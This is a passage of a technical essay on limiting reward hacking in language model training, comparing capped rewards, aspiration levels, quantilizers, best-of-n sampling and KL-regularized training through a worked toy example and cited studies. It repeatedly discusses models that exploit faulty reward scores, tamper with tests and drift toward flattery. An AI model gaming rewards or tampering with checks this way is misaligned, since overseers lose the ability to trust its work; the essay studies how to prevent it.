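| Perfectly obeyed request for a | 1 | 2 | undefined |

With a = 3, only the hack passes, so conditioning selects it every time. The capped reward also ranks it first, at 3 against 2 for the good response. A level of 2.01 would have the same effect, because both methods prevent the hack only when an honest response can reach the level. With the average target, the model produces the hack 45% of the time. No average target works well for this prompt, since even the best one, about 0.95, yields a true value of only 0.68.

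Squared distance still selects the good response, because 2 is closer to 3 than 5 is. It selects the hack once a passes 3.5. It works with a level that is somewhat too high because the hack's score is far above any honest response's, and a hack that scored 3 would have been selected.

If no labeled example has a reward of 3, the model cannot learn from the data what to do when asked for 3. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives the general condition: the policy that generated the data must reach the requested return with nonzero probability. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate and might produce the good response, the hack or something new.

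A level that suits one prompt can be too high for another. If the best honest answer to a question scores 1 and the level is 2, again only the hack passes. This is harder to avoid with learned reward models, because their scores reflect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 may not mean the same quality on a different prompt.

Russo finds a similar rise and fall with an accurate reward. In this illustration, a policy picks at random among 100 options. One reliably yields a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on a moderately high reward picks out the reliable option and does much better than weighting choices in proportion to their average rewards. When the required reward is too high, conditioning selects the volatile options that happened to yield close to 1, and the policy does worse than random choice.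 In language model training, Moskovitz and colleagues found that targets 10% above or below their estimated proxy points gave worse results than the estimates themselves.

### Whether these methods still maximize

One objection is that min(r, a) and −(r − a)² are themselves rewards, which the algorithm maximizes just as hard as it would maximize r. If the problem is maximizing a faulty score, replacing it with another faulty score may not help.

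The objection is formally correct, and it applies to more than these two rewards. Russo proves that conditioning also solves a maximization problem, and the average target maximizes closeness to the base policy. So we cannot distinguish aspiration levels from ordinary training by asking whether a method maximizes something.

If the optimizer replaces the good response with the hack, it gains 3 under the original reward, gains nothing under a cap of 2, and loses 9 under squared distance. If the scorer rated the hack at 50 instead of 5, the gain would be 48 under the original reward and still zero under the cap. A cap therefore limits how much the policy can gain from any one overestimate. It does not help against errors that raise a bad response's score from below the cap to just above it.

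Even this protection is fragile if the optimizer is strong. Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives the good response 1 instead of 2 a tenth of the time, while the hack always scores 5. The good response now has an average capped reward of 1.9 and the hack has 2. A policy that fully maximizes the average capped reward will always give the hack, however small its advantage, for a true value of −5. Conditioning weights each response by how often it passes. The good response passes nine times out of ten and the hack always passes, so the hack's share rises only from 5% to 5.5%, and the true value falls from 1.65 to 1.61.

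Repeated conditioning loses this advantage. If developers sample from the new policy, filter with the same unreliable scorer and train again, each round multiplies the odds of the good response against the hack by 0.9. After 28 rounds the two are about equally common. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is success conditioning with new samples drawn after every small step. With a pass-or-fail reward, ordinary training is thus a long series of partial conditioning steps, and it differs from a single round of conditioning largely in when developers stop.

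A target also allows more than one acceptable policy. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) keep expected totals within an acceptable range, so designers can choose among the remaining actions by safety criteria that favor conservative behavior. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. In the four-response example, maximizing the proxy reward leaves only the hack, while an average target of 2 allows policies with true values from −2 to 2. The outcome then depends on the criterion used to choose among these policies, which has to distinguish good responses from hacks in some way that the proxy reward does not. Closeness in KL divergence did this poorly in that example.

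### Whether models deliver the reward requested

A model trained on labeled responses need not pursue any reward while in use, so the objection about maximizing applies less to it. The method depends on the model producing what the user requests.

In simulated control tasks, the actual return often does not match the requested one. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports this failure in the original Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several later variants with requests 100 points apart, running each request 30 times. They consistently found a large gap between requested and actual returns. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, changing the request made almost no difference to the actual return.

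Yang and Zhang's remedy penalizes the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This mainly teaches the model to put its actions in the same order as the requests. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough request makes their model choose the action with the highest estimated value, as a maximizer would. A user could therefore remove the protection of a moderate target by requesting a higher value.

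Gaps in the training data are another source of error, because the model may not learn which actions achieve poorly represented levels of return. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment that created such gaps by removing high-quality examples. Generating several candidate actions and using a separate verifier to choose among them brought actual returns closer to the requested returns.

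Researchers have mostly used reward labels to request the best responses from language models. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) divides returns into bins, trains a dialogue model with a token for each and requests the top bin when generating responses. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) replaces the numerical label with written feedback on the response. Zhong and colleagues use two tokens, for high and low reward, mainly to make the responses within a GRPO group differ. In tests they always request high reward, and two labels do not allow a request for anything in between. With their full method, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85% accuracy on a tool-use benchmark, compared with 73.75% for ordinary GRPO from the same starting point.

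*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a requested level. It uses pairs of responses that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. If a pair scored 9 and 8, the first response counts as better when the prompt requests a score of 9, and the second when it requests 8. The underlying reward is −(g − r)², where g is the requested score and r is the response's score, so the method combines labeling with squared distance.

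They then asked a 7-billion-parameter model for answers scoring 10, 8 and 6. Its length-adjusted win rates against a reference model on a benchmark were 31.2%, 28.7% and 25.6%, so even the request for 6 beat the original model's 20.9%. The model evidently learned the order of the requests, but win rates don't measure whether a request for 8 produced answers worth 8.

Tests with other requested quantities suggest that models have difficulty hitting a target accurately. In *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in learning Prompt-based Length Control*, Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write to a given length, which is much easier to measure than quality. Of the four reward functions they tested, a linear penalty for deviation led the model to meet the length requirement most often, 70.5% of the time. A reward that decayed exponentially with distance from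 the target lowered that rate to 61.2%, but greatly improved how close responses came to the target length.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) examines requests to change a quality of a text, such as its reading level, by a certain amount. It separates errors in the requested quality from unintended changes in others, and finds these side effects even in strong models. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error, but side effects remained. A model asked for a moderate reward could likewise reach the right score by changing something the user wanted to keep.

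The rest of the prompt can also interfere with a requested reward. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that an ordinary language model infers what kind of text to produce from all the text so far, so whoever writes that text can shift the model's behavior. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate channel for control signals that the text cannot alter. These signals steered the model more strongly than prompts steered comparable open models, and they kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated those models. The signals describe features of the upcoming text, not its reward, so the experiment supports a separate channel as a more robust way to make a request but does not test whether a model can hit a chosen reward.

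## Quantilization and best-of-n sampling

Keeping only the responses that reach an aspiration level limits how many times more probable any response can become. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with this kind of limit and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a person might take, so it rarely does anything that a person would almost never do. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, and most of the evidence from language models is about that method.

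### Sampling from the top fraction

Imagine a list of every response the base policy might write to a prompt, from the highest proxy reward to the lowest. Go down the list until the base probabilities add up to q. A q-quantilizer samples from this part of the list in proportion to the base probabilities:

π_q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) / q for responses in the top fraction, and 0 below it

A response that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as q approaches zero it always gives the highest-scoring response the base policy can produce. In the earlier four-response example, the top tenth consists of the hack, which has a base probability of 1%, and 9 percentage points of the good response's probability. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives the hack 10% of the time and the good response 90%.

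Now let c(y) be any harm that the proxy reward misses, with c(y) never negative. No response is more than 1/q times as probable as before, so

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y|x) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y|x) / q) · c(y) = E₀[c] / q

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for any kind of harm and any reward model. In the example, the proxy reward for the hack is 10 points too high, so the base policy's expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. With q = 0.2, the bound is 0.5. The quantilizer outputs the hack 5% of the time, so its expected harm equals the bound. This happens because all the harm lies in the top 20%.

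Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy reward. For the guarantee to hold for every harm developers could have overlooked, it must hold even if all of the harm comes from a single response. Making that response 20 times as probable would cause 20 times the expected harm, so the policy must keep every likelihood ratio at or below 1/q. Within that limit, it earns the most proxy reward by giving the top-scoring response as much probability as it can, then the next one, until no probability is left. The resulting policy is the q-quantilizer. Developers who know more about where the harm lies may be able to do better.

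### Fixing the fraction or the level

MIRI describes quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. Conditioning on r ≥ a is exactly quantilization with q equal to the base policy's probability of reaching a. In the example, a = 2 means q = 0.2. On other prompts, the same level can correspond to a very different q:

| Base policy's chance of reaching a | Largest likelihood ratio with a fixed | Largest likelihood ratio with q fixed at 0.1 |
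| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 |

On the easy prompt, a fixed level hardly changes the policy, since most answers are already good enough. A 0.1-quantilizer would still favor the highest-scoring tenth of answers, including those with goblins. On the hard prompt, the fixed level allows expected harm to increase 100,000-fold, so it provides almost no guarantee. Developers could combine the two rules by using the level but never letting q fall below a minimum such as 0.1. This would keep the guarantee, but the policy would often miss the level on hard prompts.

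*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to reinforcement learning, using a reward threshold that the designer supplies. It does not settle when an agent could adapt the threshold itself.

An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would probably reach any reasonable level of reward. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If the base policy would write code for such a system once in ten million responses, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in a million. A satisficer that accepts any action above the level has no such limit. The reply depends on delegation being rare under the base policy, which becomes less likely as people routinely hand tasks to AI agents.

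### When quantilizing beats imitation

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of quantilizing, imitating the base policy and maximizing the proxy. In this setup, human demonstrations serve as the base policy, and an action's true value is its proxy reward plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the designers left out. Carey assumes the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations, meaning that people may forget to mention a harm but do not cause much of it themselves.

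If the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but never underrates one, quantilizing offers the best guarantee. Its true value is at least E_q[r] − k/q, compared with E₀[r] − k for imitation. This guarantee is better than imitation's only if quantilizing raises the average proxy reward by more than k(1/q − 1). In the four-response example, with k = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the increase must exceed 0.4, and it is 1.42.

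The result changes if the proxy can also underrate actions. If overrating has a limit but underrating does not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization, never from a quantilizer in between. If neither error has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The demonstrations average zero, so k = 0. A 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 on average.

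Reward models underrate some good answers. Carey's theorem covers this case if the underrating never exceeds c, but the guarantee then falls by a further c(1/q − 1). With q = 0.2 and c = 1, this further drop is 4 points, twice the reward of the good response in the example. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for an ordinary noisy reward model than for a proxy that errs only by overlooking harms.

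Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with faulty rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of human attempts. There were 901 attempts for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

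The quantilizers beat the reward maximizers on all three tasks. The maximizers stayed on the right-hand hill, fell over or trapped the ball, depending on the task. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but those with larger fractions did not, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Carey states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the maximizers were the only baseline it outperformed on all three tasks.

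In theory, quantilization should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only task in which the proxy never underestimated the true value. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, while a trained one imperfectly imitates a limited sample of attempts. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

### Best-of-n sampling

The GreaterWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But for single responses from a language model, developers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 responses, sorting them by proxy reward and picking one of the top ten at random. No response becomes more than ten times as probable as it was under ordinary sampling. Best-of-n sampling picks the top response instead.

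Best-of-n sampling also limits the likelihood ratio. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the response's base probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, so expected hidden harm can grow by at most a factor of n.

The earlier estimate of the KL divergence takes a little more work to derive. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward, and that each has only a tiny probability. Let u be a response's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a base response has a u-in-1 chance of scoring no higher. All n draws fall at or below u with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ gives the likelihood ratio at that percentile:

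likelihood ratio = n · uⁿ⁻¹

At the top, where u = 1, the ratio is n. For a median response with n = 10, it is about 0.02. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n when u is the highest of n random percentiles. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same maximum ratio and a slightly larger KL divergence of log n.

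This formula is exact only in the continuous case. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound, although many earlier papers presented it as an equality. In one example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to be drawn twice, as is usual for long answers.

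With the same maximum likelihood ratio, best-of-n and quantilization give these results in the four-response example:

| Maximum ratio | Quantilizer: share of hacks | Quantilizer: true value | Best-of-n: share of hacks | Best-of-n: true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 1.26 | 2% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.65 | 5% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100% | −5 | 63% | −2.44 |

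At a ratio of 5, both methods produce the hack about equally often, but best-of-n still produces the fair response 30% of the time and the poor one 3%. At a ratio of 100, quantilizing is worse because it gains more proxy reward, which at that ratio comes from the hack. Under the optimality theorem, quantilizing gets the highest proxy reward for a given guarantee, but this does not protect developers who choose too small a q.

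At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, the formula gives only about 10 nats, but the guarantee allows hidden harm to grow up to 60,000-fold. The next section compares these measures of movement from the base policy.

### Choosing n

In the example, true value under best-of-n peaks at 1.31 when n = 6 and turns negative at n = 34. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies where such peaks occur and how to find them. It compares the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Similarly, as n grows, the proxy is more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring response.

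Let v(u) be the average true value of responses at percentile u. A small increase in n makes responses above the percentile e^(−1/n) more probable and those below it less probable. With n = 10, the dividing line is at about the 90th percentile. The expected true value stops rising when the gains and losses cancel:

∫ v(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true value either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This holds if v(u) rises and then falls, because each increase in n shifts weight toward the top percentiles. Once the losses there outweigh the gains lower down, they do so for all larger n.

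However, the theorem is stated for any true value that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose responses are worth 0 below the 50th percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 90th, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. The expected true value rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs to 0.99 by n = 5,000. A reward model would produce this pattern if it scored crude hacks highly but excellent answers even higher. Stopping at the first peak would then give up most of the possible gain.

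Their method for choosing n, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves the equation above. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use on every response. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and closely approximates the optimal policy for KL-regularized training.

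In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the proxy agree with the true value except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. Even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ selected responses with about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n did, from around n = 50 onward.

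A more realistic test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with small proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, some with 25% of the labels wrong. Where reward hacking occurred, a well-chosen n or λ recovered the peak. The base policy was best when the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout. Noisy labels can make the peak come early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment, also with 25% of the labels wrong, in which performance declined beyond n = 16.

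Choosing n or λ well requires some measure of true value, as does setting an aspiration level. Soft selection without such tuning may help less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four settings of soft best-of-n with 75 candidates on models that choose actions from images and instructions. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding constraint violations under every type of scoring error, and the benefit was modest.

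### Lowering doubtful scores

Developers can also keep n large and distrust scores for unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so they subtract its error from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ × prediction error

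They then pick the response with the highest adjusted reward. Because that response is still one of n draws, the likelihood ratio is at most n.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 draws, with correct answers as the true value. The predictor learned only from responses to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The other two benchmarks were harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

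| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced but did not eliminate the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, the most accurate method ignored the reward and chose the most typical response. This supports the suspicion of Gao and colleagues that unfamiliar responses cause much of the damage, but it also means using the reward model did more harm than good on those tasks.

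In one case, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The adjusted reward ranked it 996th. On another problem, the adjusted reward selected an answer that was short, correct and in the right format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

The penalty works only if the predictor makes large errors on the right responses. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. Larger predictors made smaller errors but gave slightly worse results, because they could also predict the activations for unusual responses.

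Ichihara and colleagues examine simpler penalties. One penalizes responses more heavily the less probable they are under the base policy, and another the less they resemble the other sampled responses. They show that adding a KL penalty to a randomized form of best-of-n amounts to maximizing the worst-case reward over a range of errors. Their simplest variant, a penalty based on length, performed at least as well as the more complex ones.

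Carey warns that choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the base policy can lead to unlimited losses, since that action may be one the base policy almost never takes. Best-of-n sampling prevents this because it makes any action at most n times as likely as under the base policy. A penalty for departing from the base policy can then improve the choice among the n samples without having to limit losses by itself.

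### If the base policy is already harmful

Every guarantee in this section is relative to the base policy. Suppose a base policy solves a hard programming problem honestly 1% of the time and tampers with the tests 1% of the time. If developers keep only the responses that pass, half of those responses will involve tampering. If the honest rate falls to 0.01% on a harder problem while the tampering rate stays at 1%, about 99% will. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it allows so much harm that it offers no protection.

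The factor 1/q is a worst case, reached only when all the harm lies in the top fraction. If a harm is unrelated to the proxy reward, quantilizing leaves it as common as before. Reward hacks, however, tend to lie in the top fraction because they earn high scores. Developers can use a larger q or train the base policy to hack less, but both require some estimate of how often it already hacks, which is Carey's k.

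### Bounds that multiply over many steps

A language model writes its response one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If developers quantilized each token with q = 0.5, no token would become more than twice as probable, but these increases multiply, so a sequence of 20 tokens could become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the same multiplication occurs.

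How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. The total expected damage at most doubles if each step does separate damage and the steps don't affect one another. But it can grow by a factor of a million if the damage comes from a combination of steps that seem harmless individually, such as lines of code that together create a security hole.

Developers can avoid the multiplication by selecting among whole responses, as best-of-n does, because the limit of n then applies to responses of any length. But this makes performance on long tasks hard to improve. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the base policy has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so best-of-n needs on the order of a million draws. Other methods face the same trade-off, since any policy that reliably completes the task must make the correct sequences about a million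 times as probable in total.

Repeated training multiplies the bounds in the same way. If developers train a model to imitate the top tenth of its responses, then repeat the process twice, each time starting from the new model, the limit grows from 10 to 1,000. Russo shows that REINFORCE amounts to many small conditioning steps, which implies that a long training run has no useful limit of this kind unless developers keep the policy close to the original base policy. Agents that act in an environment raise the further problem of planning toward a target, which a later section covers.

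### Optimizers with few bits of choice

Picking the best of 1,024 responses takes ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices can single out one of them. Some critics conclude that a quantilizer is just an optimizer limited to a small number of such choices.

They imagine a base policy that writes random computer programs, where any given k-bit program comes up about once in 2ᵏ tries. A quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ᵏ then does at least as well as an optimizer that has to state its plan in k bits. Conversely, the optimizer can number a list of random samples from the base policy and state the position of a good one, which takes about k bits for a sample in the top 2⁻ᵏ of the distribution. The two are therefore about equally powerful, so if limiting the length of a powerful optimizer's output does not make it safe, quantilizing will not either.

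The first half of this argument depends on the base policy. A program that starts a dangerous maximizer may be short, in which case a policy that writes random programs would produce it fairly often. A policy that imitates ordinary people might write it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and ten bits of selection would raise this to at most 2⁻⁹⁰. The second half still holds, but the numbered list now contains things an ordinary person might write.

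The objection is more serious for a capable base policy. Twenty bits of selection can make a response about a million times as probable, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the probability of a harmful plan that the base policy would write once in a million responses. A value of q that was safe for an earlier model may not be safe for later models if they are more likely to produce such plans unprompted.

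## How aspiration levels relate to KL-regularized training

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling limit how much more probable any one response can become. Most reward training instead subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which is an average over responses. For developers who already use this penalty, an aspiration level for the average reward is only another way to set β, the penalty's weight, but a level for each response leads to policies that no value of β can produce.

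### The policy that KL-regularized training aims for

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. For a single prompt, define the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective for any policy π into

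E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

The optimal policy is therefore the base policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier four-response example, setting β = 1 multiplies the probabilities of the poor, fair and good responses and the hack by 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 148 respectively. After rescaling, the hack's share rises from 1% to 35%, and the true value falls from 0.63 to −0.90.

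### An average target chooses β

Now suppose developers want the policy closest to the base policy among those whose average reward is a. Let π_λ be the policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp(λr(y)), with Z_λ as its normalizing constant, and choose λ so that its average reward is a. For any policy π that also averages a,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π_λ) + λa − log Z_λ

Among policies whose average reward equals the target a, π_λ is the closest to π₀ in KL divergence. The log ratio log(π/π₀) is the sum of log(π/π_λ) and log(π_λ/π₀). The second term equals λr − log Z_λ, so its average under π is λa − log Z_λ, which is the same for every policy that meets the target. The average of the first term is the KL divergence from π to π_λ, which is zero only when π = π_λ. This policy is also the optimum of KL-regularized training with β = 1/λ.

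The average reward of π_λ increases with λ, so each target between the lowest and highest rewards corresponds to a single λ. In the example, a target of 2 corresponds to a β of about 1.24, and the best average target, 0.95, corresponds to a β of about 4.2. A target equal to the base policy's average gives λ = 0, and a lower target gives a negative λ.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies this result to several features of a text at once. In one example, the targets are that every text is about sports and half of the texts mention a female character. The algorithm samples texts from the base model, weights each by the exponential factor and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the targets. Finding λ this way is hard when the averages depend on rare responses. In the four-response example, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance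 of containing no hack, in which case no finite λ gives an average of 2.

The same result also covers conditioning on r ≥ a. If the feature is whether a response passes, meaning that its reward is at least a, and the target is a pass rate of 100%, then the policy closest to the base policy that meets the target is the base policy restricted to passing responses. Conditioning therefore solves the same kind of problem as the average target, except that it fixes the pass rate instead of the average reward.

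Developers who use KL-regularized training can fix β, the KL divergence or the average reward, and each choice picks a point on the same curve of policies. In the example, a β of 1.24, a divergence of 0.62 nats and an average reward of 2 all describe the same policy. The choices have different effects when the reward changes. If every reward becomes ten times as large, a fixed β gives a much more aggressive policy, while multiplying the reward target by ten keeps the policy the same. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect with a fixed β, but a reward target has to move by the same amount to keep the policy the same.

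If the target applies to the average over all prompts, the solution also uses the same β for every prompt. Training then keeps favoring higher scores on prompts where the base policy's answers were already good enough. The equivalence holds for the exact optimum, which a real training run only approximates.

### What a cap on each response adds

With a capped reward, min(r, a), KL-regularized training multiplies the probability of every response that reaches a by the same factor, exp(a/β). In the example with a cap of 2, the good response stays 19 times as common as the hack whatever β is. Without the cap, it is 19 · exp(−3/β) times as common, which is always less than 19. No value of β can therefore make up for a missing cap, and neither can an average target:

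| β | Hack share, no cap | True value, no cap | Hack share, cap of 2 | True value, cap of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.68 | 1.4% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.56 | 1.8% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 35% | −0.90 | 2.6% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 94% | −4.62 | 4.0% | 1.48 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | −5 | 5.0% | 1.65 |

The capped reward is the same for every response whose reward r reaches the cap a, so the KL penalty determines how the policy divides its probability among them. As the penalty's coefficient β approaches zero, the policy approaches the base policy conditioned on r ≥ a, which is a quantilizer.

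The combination also limits the likelihood ratio. If all capped rewards lie between m and a, then Z is at least exp(m/β), so

π*(y) / π₀(y) = exp(min(r(y), a)/β) / Z ≤ exp((a − m)/β)

The expected amount of any hidden harm grows by at most this factor, which is the same kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives. In the example with β = 1, the limit is e², or about 7.4, and the largest actual ratio is 2.6. Without a cap, the a in this formula becomes the highest score the reward model gives to any response, which developers usually don't know.

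The limit grows quickly as β shrinks, reaching about 485 million at β = 0.1. A second limit does not depend on β. All responses that reach the cap have the same likelihood ratio, and their total probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/P₀(r ≥ a), which is 5 in the example. On a hard prompt where the base policy reaches the cap once in 100,000 tries, the second limit is 100,000, but with β = 1 the first still holds the ratio to 7.4. The first limit therefore avoids the main weakness of conditioning on a fixed level, but the policy will still almost never reach the level on that prompt.

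A moderate β also reduces the harm from setting the cap too high. With a cap of 3, which only the hack reaches, conditioning gives a true value of −5. With β = 1, the hack's share is 7% and the true value is 0.90. A moderate β also limits the effect of scoring errors. Suppose these errors lower the good response's average capped reward from 2 to 1.9. A full maximizer then always gives the hack, but with β = 1 the hack's odds against the good response rise by only about 11%. With β = 0.01 they rise 22,000-fold, so β must not be much smaller than the differences caused by scoring errors.

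A cap on reward also changes which kinds of responses become more common. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), KL-regularized training makes a trait more common if exp(r/β) has a higher average among the base model's responses with the trait than among those without it. Suppose plain answers always score 1, while flattering answers score 0 or 2 equally often. With β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 2.7 for plain answers and 4.2 for flattering ones, so flattery becomes more common even though both kinds have the same average reward. Capping the reward at 1 lowers the flattering average to 1.9, so plain answers become more common instead.

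Some developers periodically reset the base policy in the penalty to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after k such rounds is the same as after one round with β divided by k. The first limit, measured from the original base policy, is then raised to the power k, while the second stays the same. With a fixed cap, repeated rounds therefore move the policy toward conditioning on r ≥ a instead of toward the highest-scoring hack. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β led to similar proxy rewards, but resets led to significantly higher true reward, a difference the formula cannot explain.

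Not all developers use a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without one. It calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy. Capping the reward at a changes the proxy, but it corrects only the excess above a and leaves any wrong ranking below a unchanged.

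### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

When the trained policy gives a response a million times as often as the base policy, that response adds log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the average in the KL divergence. In chi-squared divergence, it adds about a million. A third measure is the largest ratio of any response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. A quantilizer keeps this ratio as small as possible for the average proxy reward it achieves.

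*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts all three measures on one scale, Rényi divergence. KL divergence has order 1, the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has infinite order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a limit of the same size is at least as strict at a higher order.

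The choice of measure matters even if the target stays the same. Among policies with an average proxy reward of 2 in the four-response example, those closest to the base policy are:

| Measure of distance | Poor | Fair | Good | Hack | True value |
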